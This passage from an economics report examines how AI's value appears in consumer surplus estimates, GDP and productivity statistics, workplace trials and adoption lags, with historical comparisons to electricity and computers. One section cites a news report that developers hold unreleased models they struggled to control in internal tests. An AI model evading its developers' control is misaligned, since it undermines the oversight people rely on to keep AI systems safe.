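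Adding the Stanford estimate to GDP could count some of AI's value twice, because the estimate includes all of the value that respondents place on AI at work. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, which raised their median WTA by about $9 after allowing for other characteristics. An accountant might refuse money to give up AI for a month because they would have to work late. That would be a real loss to the accountant, but the extra accounting that AI makes possible already counts towards GDP when the firm sells it.

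The one-month period could bias the result either way. The economists think people might demand more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year. A student, for example, can postpone some projects for a month but not for a school year. But people with a year to adjust could find other ways of doing things, and the monthly loss might shrink.

*What AI is actually worth* deducts a further amount for substitutes such as Google Search and Wikipedia. This is a mistake, because respondents had to give up only AI tools and could keep the rest of the internet. Anyone who considered search a good replacement would already have accepted a low offer. The blog also points out that respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, but this shows that AI products can replace one another and is little evidence of how easily people could manage without any of them.

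### Who keeps the gains

The same distinction explains how AI could be worth $124.50 a month to the average user when, according to the blog, about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users turn down a $20 subscription. They can use the free version, so the $20 buys only the improvement from free to paid. They can also switch to a rival, so no single company can charge them much even if AI as a whole is very valuable to them. Egan and colleagues found that consumers differ much more in their taste for AI in general than for particular providers. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, stayed for a year, and switching increased around major model releases.

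The Stanford paper compares its $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The revenue figure is based on the research firm Gartner's forecast of end-user spending, not on a record of what consumers paid. Another calculation gives a similar answer. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, and that consumer sales make up about 20% of Anthropic's. These shares come to about $14 billion a year when applied to the companies' run rates at that time, which were $20 billion and $9 billion.

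If the $172 billion estimate of surplus is right, sellers receive at most 8% of the combined total of surplus and consumer revenue. The 8% is an upper limit because the revenue is worldwide and the surplus is only American. For 2024, Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's comparison of $97 billion of surplus with roughly $7 billion of US revenue, which puts the sellers' share at about 7%. But if surplus in the later period were only the $16 billion implied by the median, the upper limit on the sellers' share would rise from 8% to nearly half.

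Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their result with a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of what society gained from the major new technologies of 1950 to 2000. Competitors copy inventions and bring prices down, so most of the benefit goes to customers. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because Nordhaus's figure concerns innovators' profits, while AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing and staff.

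*What AI is actually worth* argues that AI companies' revenue has already overtaken the benefit to consumers. It compares US revenue of $80 billion to $100 billion a year with a reduced surplus of about $25 billion. But most of that revenue comes from businesses, whose gains the surveys don't measure. A fair comparison would either add business customers' gains to the surplus or remove their payments from the revenue.

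### Adding benefits to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and other economists have proposed a supplement to GDP called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. It adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods to the production that GDP already counts. In rough terms,

growth in GDP-B = growth in GDP + change in surplus ÷ GDP.

Collis reports that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2004 to 2017. Improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, would have added 0.63 points. The published increase of $56 billion for generative AI between July 2025 and March 2026 is about 0.2% of a $31 trillion economy. The increase would be about $12 billion, or 0.04%, if it were calculated with the median instead of the mean.

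The change in surplus is more informative here than its level. The $172 billion surplus from AI is about half a per cent of US GDP, but comparing AI's surplus with the market value of everything else makes AI look relatively large. Every good produces some consumer surplus, and GDP leaves out nearly all of it. A household, for example, pays very little for tap water but would demand a great deal to go without it for a month.

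GDP-B also differs from the "AI GDP" of Korinek and McKelvey, who value free use at the cost of the computing it requires. Under their method, a free answer that costs a tenth of a cent to produce has the same value whether it settles a bet or helps someone recognise a serious illness. WTA can reflect the difference, but only as well as people can judge it in advance.

### Use that leaves little trace

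Some AI use appears in neither revenue figures nor these surveys. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them. A hospital that wants to keep patient records private can download such a model and run it on its own servers. The developer earns nothing and may never learn that the hospital uses it. The national accounts count the hospital's servers as investment and could eventually count any extra treatment the hospital provides as output, but no record connects that output with AI.

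Private use at home is even harder to detect. A hobbyist who runs a model on a laptop buys no tokens, and Korinek and McKelvey's estimates miss this use because they start from data centres. The hobbyist might answer a WTA survey, but could reasonably be unsure whether giving up "access" to AI tools includes deleting the model. Surveys could remove this ambiguity by asking specifically about models that people run themselves. When a customer pays a company other than the developer to host an open-weight model, the payment is recorded, but as the host's revenue.

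The value of AI built into other products is also hard to measure, because people can't easily give up the AI and keep the rest. The Stanford economists acknowledge that respondents may overlook AI in search results and customer service, which would make the estimate too low. A person who gives up chatbots for a month still sees AI answers at the top of a search page, but asking them to give up the search engine would measure the value of search as a whole.

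An experiment can isolate what AI adds to search by giving some people a search tool with AI and others one without it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) uses live events to test whether AI chat helps people search. The researchers value a search by how much each participant would pay for the event they chose. They measure this with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which a participant states a maximum price and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the participant buys at the drawn price. Participants do best to state their true maximum, because overstating it risks paying too much and understating it risks missing a good deal.

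This method can also detect harm, which matters because people don't always choose the AI in the services they use. A customer-service chatbot may save a caller twenty minutes on hold, or it may keep the caller from reaching the only employee who can fix the problem. The company's accounts show lower staff costs in both cases.

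## Does AI show up in productivity statistics?

When a company handles the same number of customer calls with fewer staff, its output per hour rises. If enough companies do this, national productivity should rise too. US labour productivity grew 2.1% in 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and puts the average since 1947 at 2.2% a year. AI may have contributed to the recent growth, but growth this close to the long-run average doesn't prove that it did.

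### Calculating productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of the hours worked by employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out most of government, non-profit organisations and households. If AI saves time for a public-school teacher, the headline figure doesn't change.

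Total factor productivity (TFP) also allows for capital and for workers' skills. Roughly,

TFP growth = output growth − s × capital growth − (1 − s) × labour growth,

where s is capital's share of total costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), private nonfarm output rose 2.6% in 2025. Capital grew 2.7%, and labour grew 1.1% after an adjustment for workers' age, education and sex. Combined inputs grew 1.7%, which left 0.8% for TFP after rounding.

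The same accounts split the growth in labour productivity into its sources.

| Private nonfarm business | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| From more capital per hour | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| From a more skilled workforce | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| From TFP | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

A firm that buys faster servers adds capital per hour worked, while a firm that gets more work out of its existing servers raises total factor productivity (TFP). But TFP is a residual, so it also includes economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms and errors in the other figures.

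### How much the figures change

BLS publishes its first estimate of labour productivity about five weeks after a quarter ends and a revised one about a month later. It revises the figures again when better data on output and hours arrive. The first estimates for recent quarters, all annualised, come from Ferreira's *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (The Productivity Institute, 2026), dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps By 1.4% In Q2, Unrevised From Preliminary Estimate* (2026) and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

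| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The average revision in these four quarters was about 0.8 percentage points. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 did not change at its first scheduled revision in September but was revised later in the autumn.

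Annual figures are also revised, though by less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) made large revisions in March, when it lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. Its output estimates stayed the same, so measured productivity rose, and average growth since the end of 2019 went from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. TFP estimates take longer to settle. The Bureau's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised 2024 TFP growth in private business by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5%, nine months after the first estimate was published.

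### Why buying AI doesn't raise GDP by itself

Suppose an insurer pays an American developer $1 million a year for AI that drafts letters to customers. The developer's value added rises by $1 million, but the insurer's falls by the same amount because the AI is an intermediate input, so GDP doesn't change. If the insurer's staff then have time to serve more customers, and the insurer sells $3 million more insurance to households, GDP rises by $3 million.

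The insurer might instead sell the same amount of insurance with fewer hours of work. GDP still doesn't change, but output per hour rises. Productivity statistics can therefore show an AI effect that GDP doesn't, as long as the hours data are accurate and the deflator accounts for any improvement in service.

Some AI spending raises GDP directly. Household subscriptions count as final consumption. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning roughly $14 billion a year from consumers, which would be less than 0.05% of US GDP even if all of it came from Americans. Sales to foreign customers count as exports. Data centres count as investment, as does software that a firm expects to use for more than a year.

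Output is hard to measure for software that firms write for themselves. Nobody sells it, so the national accounts value it mainly by what it costs to produce. If AI lets ten programmers do the work of twenty, a firm may spend half as much to get the same program. Measured output would then fall unless statisticians used a price index that fell by the same proportion. This matters because programming is one of the heaviest uses of AI.

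### Brynjolfsson's argument

In early 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist behind the consumer surplus estimates, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI had begun to show up in US productivity statistics. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises the article. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of job growth by about 403,000 jobs, while Brynjolfsson put GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 3.7%. Strong output growth with fewer added workers implies higher productivity. He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

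Brynjolfsson explained the timing with the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips while firms invest in reorganising their work and rises once the investment pays off. He thought the United States was leaving the investment phase and entering a "harvest phase". He co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI, so he has a financial interest in firms believing that AI is profitable. He acknowledged that productivity data are noisy and that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

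The later data were less favourable. Nonfarm output grew at only a 1.5% rate in the fourth quarter, and Ferreira reports full-year productivity growth of 2.1%, down from 3.0% in 2024. Brynjolfsson was right that the jobs revision would raise measured productivity, but it raised the 2024 figures too, so productivity growth slowed in 2025 while the use of AI at work was spreading. TFP growth also slowed, from 1.5% to 0.8%.

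Indeed Hiring Lab contrasts that slowdown with software investment, which grew 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024 and which BLS treats as a proxy for AI adoption. The proxy is loose because software investment also includes payroll systems and video games. The contrast still raises the possibility that AI's contribution shows up in capital per hour rather than in TFP. The 2025 accounts give this little support, since the contribution of capital per hour also fell. However, the preliminary capital figures for the latest year use only six broad asset types, compared with 90 in the final version, so they don't show computers or software separately.

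The 2026 figures seem to fit Brynjolfsson's view better. In the third quarter, output rose at a rate of 4.9% while hours didn't change, so productivity grew at its fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month, and suggests that the productivity surge could explain the weak hiring. But productivity grew 2.4% over four quarters, almost the same as its average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, and about half of that period came before most workers had heard of generative AI.

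The most striking increase was at nonfinancial corporations, where productivity rose 5.0% over four quarters. AI could be part of the reason, but statisticians calculate these companies' output from costs and incomes, whereas they calculate output for the headline figure mainly from spending. The two methods should agree in principle but often don't, so the wide gap between the figures may reflect measurement as much as technology. Profits per unit of output also rose 18.7%, which could mean either more efficient production or higher prices relative to costs.

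### Other explanations for the growth

The business cycle can produce the same pattern as AI. When demand picks up, firms often get more from their existing staff before they hire, so output per hour jumps. Output per hour can also rise in a downturn, because younger and less educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs, which leaves a more skilled workforce. The surge in the third quarter of 2020, which nobody attributes to AI, came as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns.

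The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure might explain much of the GDP growth that Brynjolfsson cited. This is a good objection to using GDP growth as evidence, but a weaker one to using productivity, which also accounts for the hours spent building data centres. If a $1 billion data centre contains $600 million of imported equipment, the accounts add $1 billion of investment and subtract $600 million of imports, so GDP rises by $400 million. If American workers spend 4 million hours on the project, they produce $100 an hour. In an economy that already averages $100 an hour, the data centre raises GDP and leaves productivity unchanged.

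A finished data centre needs few workers, so selling its computing power can raise output per hour across the economy. That gain comes from having more capital and can occur before the customers who rent the computers become more productive.

Imports can also distort the timing of measured GDP growth. An imported server should add nothing to GDP in any quarter. But if statisticians record the import in March and the matching investment in April, GDP looks too low in the first quarter and too high in the second. The Productivity Institute describes how a rush to import goods ahead of new tariffs caused swings of this kind in early 2025. Measured productivity grew at a 4.1% rate in the second quarter, and some of that was probably a rebound.

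### Trials of AI at work

National figures can't show how much workers would have produced without AI, but experiments can, because they compare similar people with and without access to it. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) reviewed many of these studies for a US Senate committee.

One of the earliest large studies followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 34%, while the most experienced hardly gained. The staggered introduction let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with others who were still waiting for it, although the company didn't assign it at random.

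In software, randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. An early 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the opposite. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

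Both results may be right. Less experienced programmers tend to gain more from AI, and counting completed tasks is different from measuring how long one task takes. METR's developers also knew their code so well that explaining a problem to an AI model could take longer than fixing it. Their mistaken beliefs matter beyond this study because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people how much time they save.

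METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and described the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were ones on which it was likely to help less.

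Experiments in online retail come closer to measuring a firm's output. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a large cross-border shopping platform that added AI to seven parts of its service and randomly assigned customers or products to the new version. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to a 16.3% increase, depending on the use. Labour, capital and prices were the same for both groups, so the researchers count higher sales as a gain in TFP. This is reasonable for the platform but may overstate the gain for a country, because a shopper who buys a coat there might otherwise have bought one from a rival.

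Trials can also show that AI makes people's work worse. In an experiment that Rinehart describes, researchers chose 18 realistic business tasks that AI could do well. People using AI completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster. But on a complex management problem chosen to be beyond the model, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. An average over easily tested tasks would therefore overstate the gain from using AI on everything.

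### From a task to a firm

A time saving on one task is a smaller percentage of the whole job. Suppose a claims handler spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing letters, and AI cuts that time by 40%. The handler saves 4 hours and can do the same week's work in 36, so potential output rises by 11%. If only a third of the handlers use AI, the department's potential gain is less than 4%. If every claim also has to wait for a building inspector who is already at capacity, the department settles no more claims than before.

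Rinehart also reports a similar result from a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. People who used an AI tool spent 31% less time on email and finished shared documents faster, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Workers could change how they wrote emails on their own, but cutting meetings required their colleagues to change too.

Firms may also need to move people between tasks. At the National Bank of Slovakia, researchers randomly gave staff access to generative AI. Employees in routine jobs had some of the largest individual gains, but AI was most useful for non-routine work. A simulation suggested that matching people to tasks better would raise the bank's total output by more than 7%, but the bank would have to redesign jobs to get this gain.

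Workers can also spend the time they save on longer breaks, more careful checking or work that customers don't pay for. A support centre that resolves issues faster won't receive more calls as a result, so its productivity rises only if it cuts hours or finds other work for its agents.

### What firms and payrolls show

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may overlook small gains, and their forecasts may reflect enthusiasm, but they have little reason to hide a large gain that has already happened.

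A study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States was more positive, finding that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. More productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, which would make its effect look too large. The study therefore predicted each European firm's adoption from the rates among comparable American firms. This removes only some of the bias, because industries that adopt AI quickly in both regions may be growing faster for other reasons.

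The gains in this study went to medium-sized and large firms, with no significant effect among small ones. The gains were also larger at firms that spent more on training and software. An extra percentage point of spending on training increased the effect of AI by 5.9%, while an extra point on software increased it by 2.4%. The adopting firms didn't cut jobs.

Denmark's records allow a more direct check on workers' reports. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, then linked their answers to official data on jobs and pay. Chatbots were already common, and many employers encouraged their use. Workers reported average time savings of 2.8%, but the effects on pay and employment were close to zero in every occupation.

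These results are evidence against the idea that AI had transformed these jobs by 2024. They don't prove that productivity stayed the same, because payroll records don't show output and a worker who produces 3% more may not get a raise for years. They also don't cover the AI agents of 2026, which handle much longer tasks.

Using American payroll data, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while it rose 6% to 9% for older workers. Ryan Nunn of Yale's Budget Lab found no strong evidence of an effect from AI in the data behind the monthly jobs reports. Even if AI caused the fall, these young workers are too small a share of the workforce to change national output per hour much.

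### Adding up the gains

Economists can estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effect on individual tasks. For small changes,

aggregate TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

The formula weights each task by its share of the economy's total costs. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 20%, and those tasks account for 10% of total costs, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources.

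The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would reduce labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total saving was 14.4%. The result was

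4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considered even this too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn, and reduced the estimate to about 0.53%.

The survey by Bick and colleagues provides newer inputs for the second quarter of 2026. Workers reported that AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of hours. Without AI, the work done in 100 hours would have taken 102.2, including 8.5 (6.3 + 2.2) on the assisted tasks. The affected share is therefore 8.3%, and the labour saving on those tasks is 26%. With Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs, the total cost saving on those tasks is 13.8%.

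| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's ten-year forecast | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Workers' reports, second quarter of 2026 | 8.3% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| Acemoglu's share, with labour time halved | 4.6% | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| AI used on all of the 20% | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |

The share of tasks explains the whole difference between the first two rows. The saving per task has hardly changed, but workers already use AI for nearly twice as much work as Acemoglu expected by 2034. The 23% was the weakest of the original inputs. It came from a study of whether it was worthwhile for firms to automate visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and the study predated most of the fall in AI prices.

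The share of tasks also has the most room to grow. Spreading AI from 4.6% of tasks to all of them would make the affected share 22 times as large, while eliminating all labour costs on Acemoglu's tasks would make the saving 3.7 times as large. But larger savings are plausible too. Rinehart cites a trial with 137 law students in which AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six legal tasks, equivalent to cutting the time per unit of work by 33% to 57%.

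The 1.1% figure relies on workers' own estimates of their time savings, and METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt such estimates. If workers save half as much time as they think, the gain is about 0.6%, close to Acemoglu's figure. The calculation also assumes that firms turn all the saved time into output, and it doesn't subtract what they pay for AI. On the other hand, people who use AI tend to earn more than average, so their hours should have a larger weight.

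The formula also leaves out anything that isn't a cheaper way of doing an existing task. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention" that, like the microscope, makes research more productive. A new drug discovered with AI could be worth far more than the hours the chemists saved, but the formula would count only those hours.

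### The smallest effect the statistics could detect

Suppose productivity growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. An economist compares average growth over n years with AI to average growth over m earlier years. By the usual statistical standard, the smallest change that stands out from the noise is about

2σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

For the United States, 1 percentage point is a reasonable round number for σ. The business cycle from 2007 to 2019 provides 12 earlier years of data.

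| Years of data with AI | Smallest detectable rise in annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |

Even an effect of exactly this size would escape detection about half the time, because bad luck could pull measured growth below the threshold.

The estimates from tasks and surveys are all too small to detect. Acemoglu's forecast is less than 0.07 points a year. The 1.1% from workers' reports, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, is about 0.3 points a year. Labour productivity might rise by 0.6 points a year if firms also invested enough to keep capital in proportion to the extra output. The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years is about 0.5 points a year. With only 12 years of earlier data, the economist could never detect an effect of 0.5 points, however long they waited, because the average for those earlier years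 is uncertain by more than that.

Adding earlier decades of data would not reduce this uncertainty, because the underlying trend has changed. Private nonfarm productivity grew 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, a slowdown of more than a point that had nothing to do with generative AI. Annual growth since the end of 2019 has been 0.8 points faster than in the previous cycle, slightly below the 1-point threshold that the formula above gives for a period of this length.

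The comparison also assumes that growth without AI would have continued at its old rate. Baily and colleagues doubt this, because the gains from earlier digital technology, including older kinds of machine learning, may be fading. Generative AI would then have to replace those gains before it could raise growth, so it could add half a percentage point a year without any increase in the national growth rate.

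A larger effect would stand out in the statistics, after about two years if AI added 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth and after about six if it added 1 point. To attribute the increase to AI, economists would still have to show that it was concentrated in the firms and industries that used AI most.

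## Why do economic indicators trail capability, and by how long?

AI's effect on productivity may be missing from the statistics because it is too small to detect, or because it hasn't happened yet. A new capability can raise output only after it reaches customers and changes how they work, which takes time, and statisticians then need more time to measure the change.

| Source of delay | Dated example | Rough length |
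|---|---|---|
| Release | OpenAI's strongest internal model in November 2026, compared with its best public one | About two months of progress |
| Purchase and approval | US firms that planned in early 2025 to use AI | Up to six months |
| Learning | ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which few people used until August 2025 | Nearly a year |
| Redesign of work | Software teams since coding agents became reliable in December 2025 | A year so far, and unfinished |
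| Complementary investment | Reorganisation since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 | About three years, by Brynjolfsson's account |
| Publication and revision | Hours worked in spring 2024, which BLS revised in March 2026 | Five weeks to 20 months |

These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total delay. A firm can train its staff on one model while its lawyers review the next. A developer starts earning money as soon as customers buy access to a model, but national productivity rises only after people have also changed how they work.

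The six-month estimate for purchase comes from firms' answers to a Census Bureau survey. Those answers predicted adoption well in the first half of 2025, but they describe firms that already had plans to adopt AI. Other firms can take much longer. Baily and colleagues cite case studies of information services, health care, finance and electricity, in which regulation, skill shortages and high costs often held back adoption.

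Developers can shorten the learning stage by working directly with customers. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI's engineers do this with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers use AI advice on pesticides.

Publication usually adds only a few weeks to the lag, although BLS's March 2026 revisions went back to a quarter that had ended 20 months earlier.

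### Capability that no customer can buy

Developers finish models before they sell them, and they may never sell some. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies say that both hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

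The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models, but some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

OpenAI has published one measure of the gap, log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads the company's chart as showing scores of about 0.76 for OpenAI's best public model and 0.73 for an internal one. The score fell from about 0.87 to 0.73 during 2026, so the 0.03 gap is roughly two months of progress at that year's pace. The internal model can still be "far more powerful", because the score leaves out gains from reasoning at length and a small drop can bring new abilities. OpenAI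 associates the fall below 0.8 with breakthroughs in mathematics.

A model that only its developer uses earns nothing directly, and it appears in the company's accounts as a cost because the developer pays for the computers that run it. National accounts don't capture its value either, because they generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs. Suppose an internal model uses $50 million of computing to do research that would have cost $1 billion in salaries. National accounts would record roughly $50 million of research, although the company might have gained twenty times as much. Revenue would rise only later, if the research led to a better product.

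The release delay would have no upper limit if developers never released their best models. Revenue would then depend on the best model a company was willing to sell, which might be years behind the best one it had. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. A company could still sell products that rely on an internal model without giving customers direct access to it. That would restore some revenue, but buyers would be paying for a narrow part of what the model could do.

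### Electric motors in factories

Economists often compare AI with electricity because the gains from electric power took a long time to arrive. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts the economic historian Paul David's finding that by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

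David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared.

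Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which fell sharply only after 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small generators at individual plants. The rest came from the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners often just added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which saved some energy but left the building and the order of work unchanged.

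The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant, rather than around a shaft. Without heavy shafting overhead, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. One department could shut down for changes while the others kept running. But a factory owner needed a new building to get most of these benefits, and it made little sense to abandon an old one that still worked. Many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s.

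Rising wages contributed to the surge along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully at the same time as electric power made it possible.

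Britain's experience supports this explanation. British factories adopted electric power later than American ones but had caught up by the end of the 1930s, because they could copy methods others had already worked out. Yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the difference between the two countries to American managers' experience with high wages and to the large number of American high-school graduates. A technology can therefore spread faster in a country that adopts it late and still raise productivity less there.

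### Computers and Solow's remark

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This line gave rise to the term "Solow paradox". Stand-Up Economist's *Solow’s computer age quote* traced the line to its source.

One explanation is that computers made up too small a share of GDP and of the capital stock to matter much, an argument Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided only 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% by 1990. Steam power went through a similar phase. The IMF (2025) reports the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

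The gains from computers appeared first in the industries that bought the most computers. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares two groups of American manufacturers.

| Labour productivity growth per year | Before 1973 | 1990–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing sectors that invested heavily in computers | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Other manufacturing sectors | 3.1% | 2.6% |

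The comparison isn't an experiment, and the heavy buyers of computers may have had other advantages, but the two groups had grown at similar rates before computers spread. National productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about eight years after Solow's remark, and slowed again in the following decade.

The length of the delay depends on the starting point, and those eight years are only one measure. Baily and colleagues count some fifty years, because engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s. Counting from the first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, gives about 25 years. For AI, the productivity delay so far is about six years from GPT-3, four from ChatGPT and one from the first reliable coding agents.

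David and Wright warn against using such precedents as timetables. In their view, the history of electricity showed that it was too early in the 1980s to be disappointed with computers. But it couldn't show whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on decisions that companies and governments had not yet made.

### Hidden investment and the J-curve

When a firm reorganises around a new technology, it trains people, rewrites procedures and builds software for its own use. This work can create a valuable asset, but accountants and statisticians record little of it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later.

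Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In the first year of a reorganisation, 20 of them redesign the firm's processes instead of producing goods. In the second year, 10 do. Each year that a worker spends on redesign creates an asset worth $100,000, the value of the goods the worker would otherwise have made. The asset adds 20% of that value to the firm's output in every later year.

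| Year | Workers on redesign | Hidden investment | Extra output from earlier redesign | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 20 | $2.0 million | $0 | $8.0 million | $80,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $9.4 million | $94,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $0 | $0.6 million | $10.6 million | $106,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the first year, then rises by about 18% and 13% over the next two years, which takes it above its starting level. Its graph is roughly J-shaped. But the firm's underlying efficiency never changed. In year 1 its workers produced $10 million as before, but $2 million of that was an asset that nobody recorded. In year 3 they produced $10 million, and the unrecorded asset contributed another $0.6 million. The firm recovers its lost output by year 7.

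In growth rates, the error is

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = a × growth of hidden capital − b × growth of hidden investment,

where a is hidden capital's share of income and b is hidden investment as a share of output. Early on, firms increase their hidden investment quickly and have little hidden capital to show for it, so the error is negative. Later, investment levels off while the capital pays out, and the error turns positive. Once both grow at the same rate over the long run, the error disappears.

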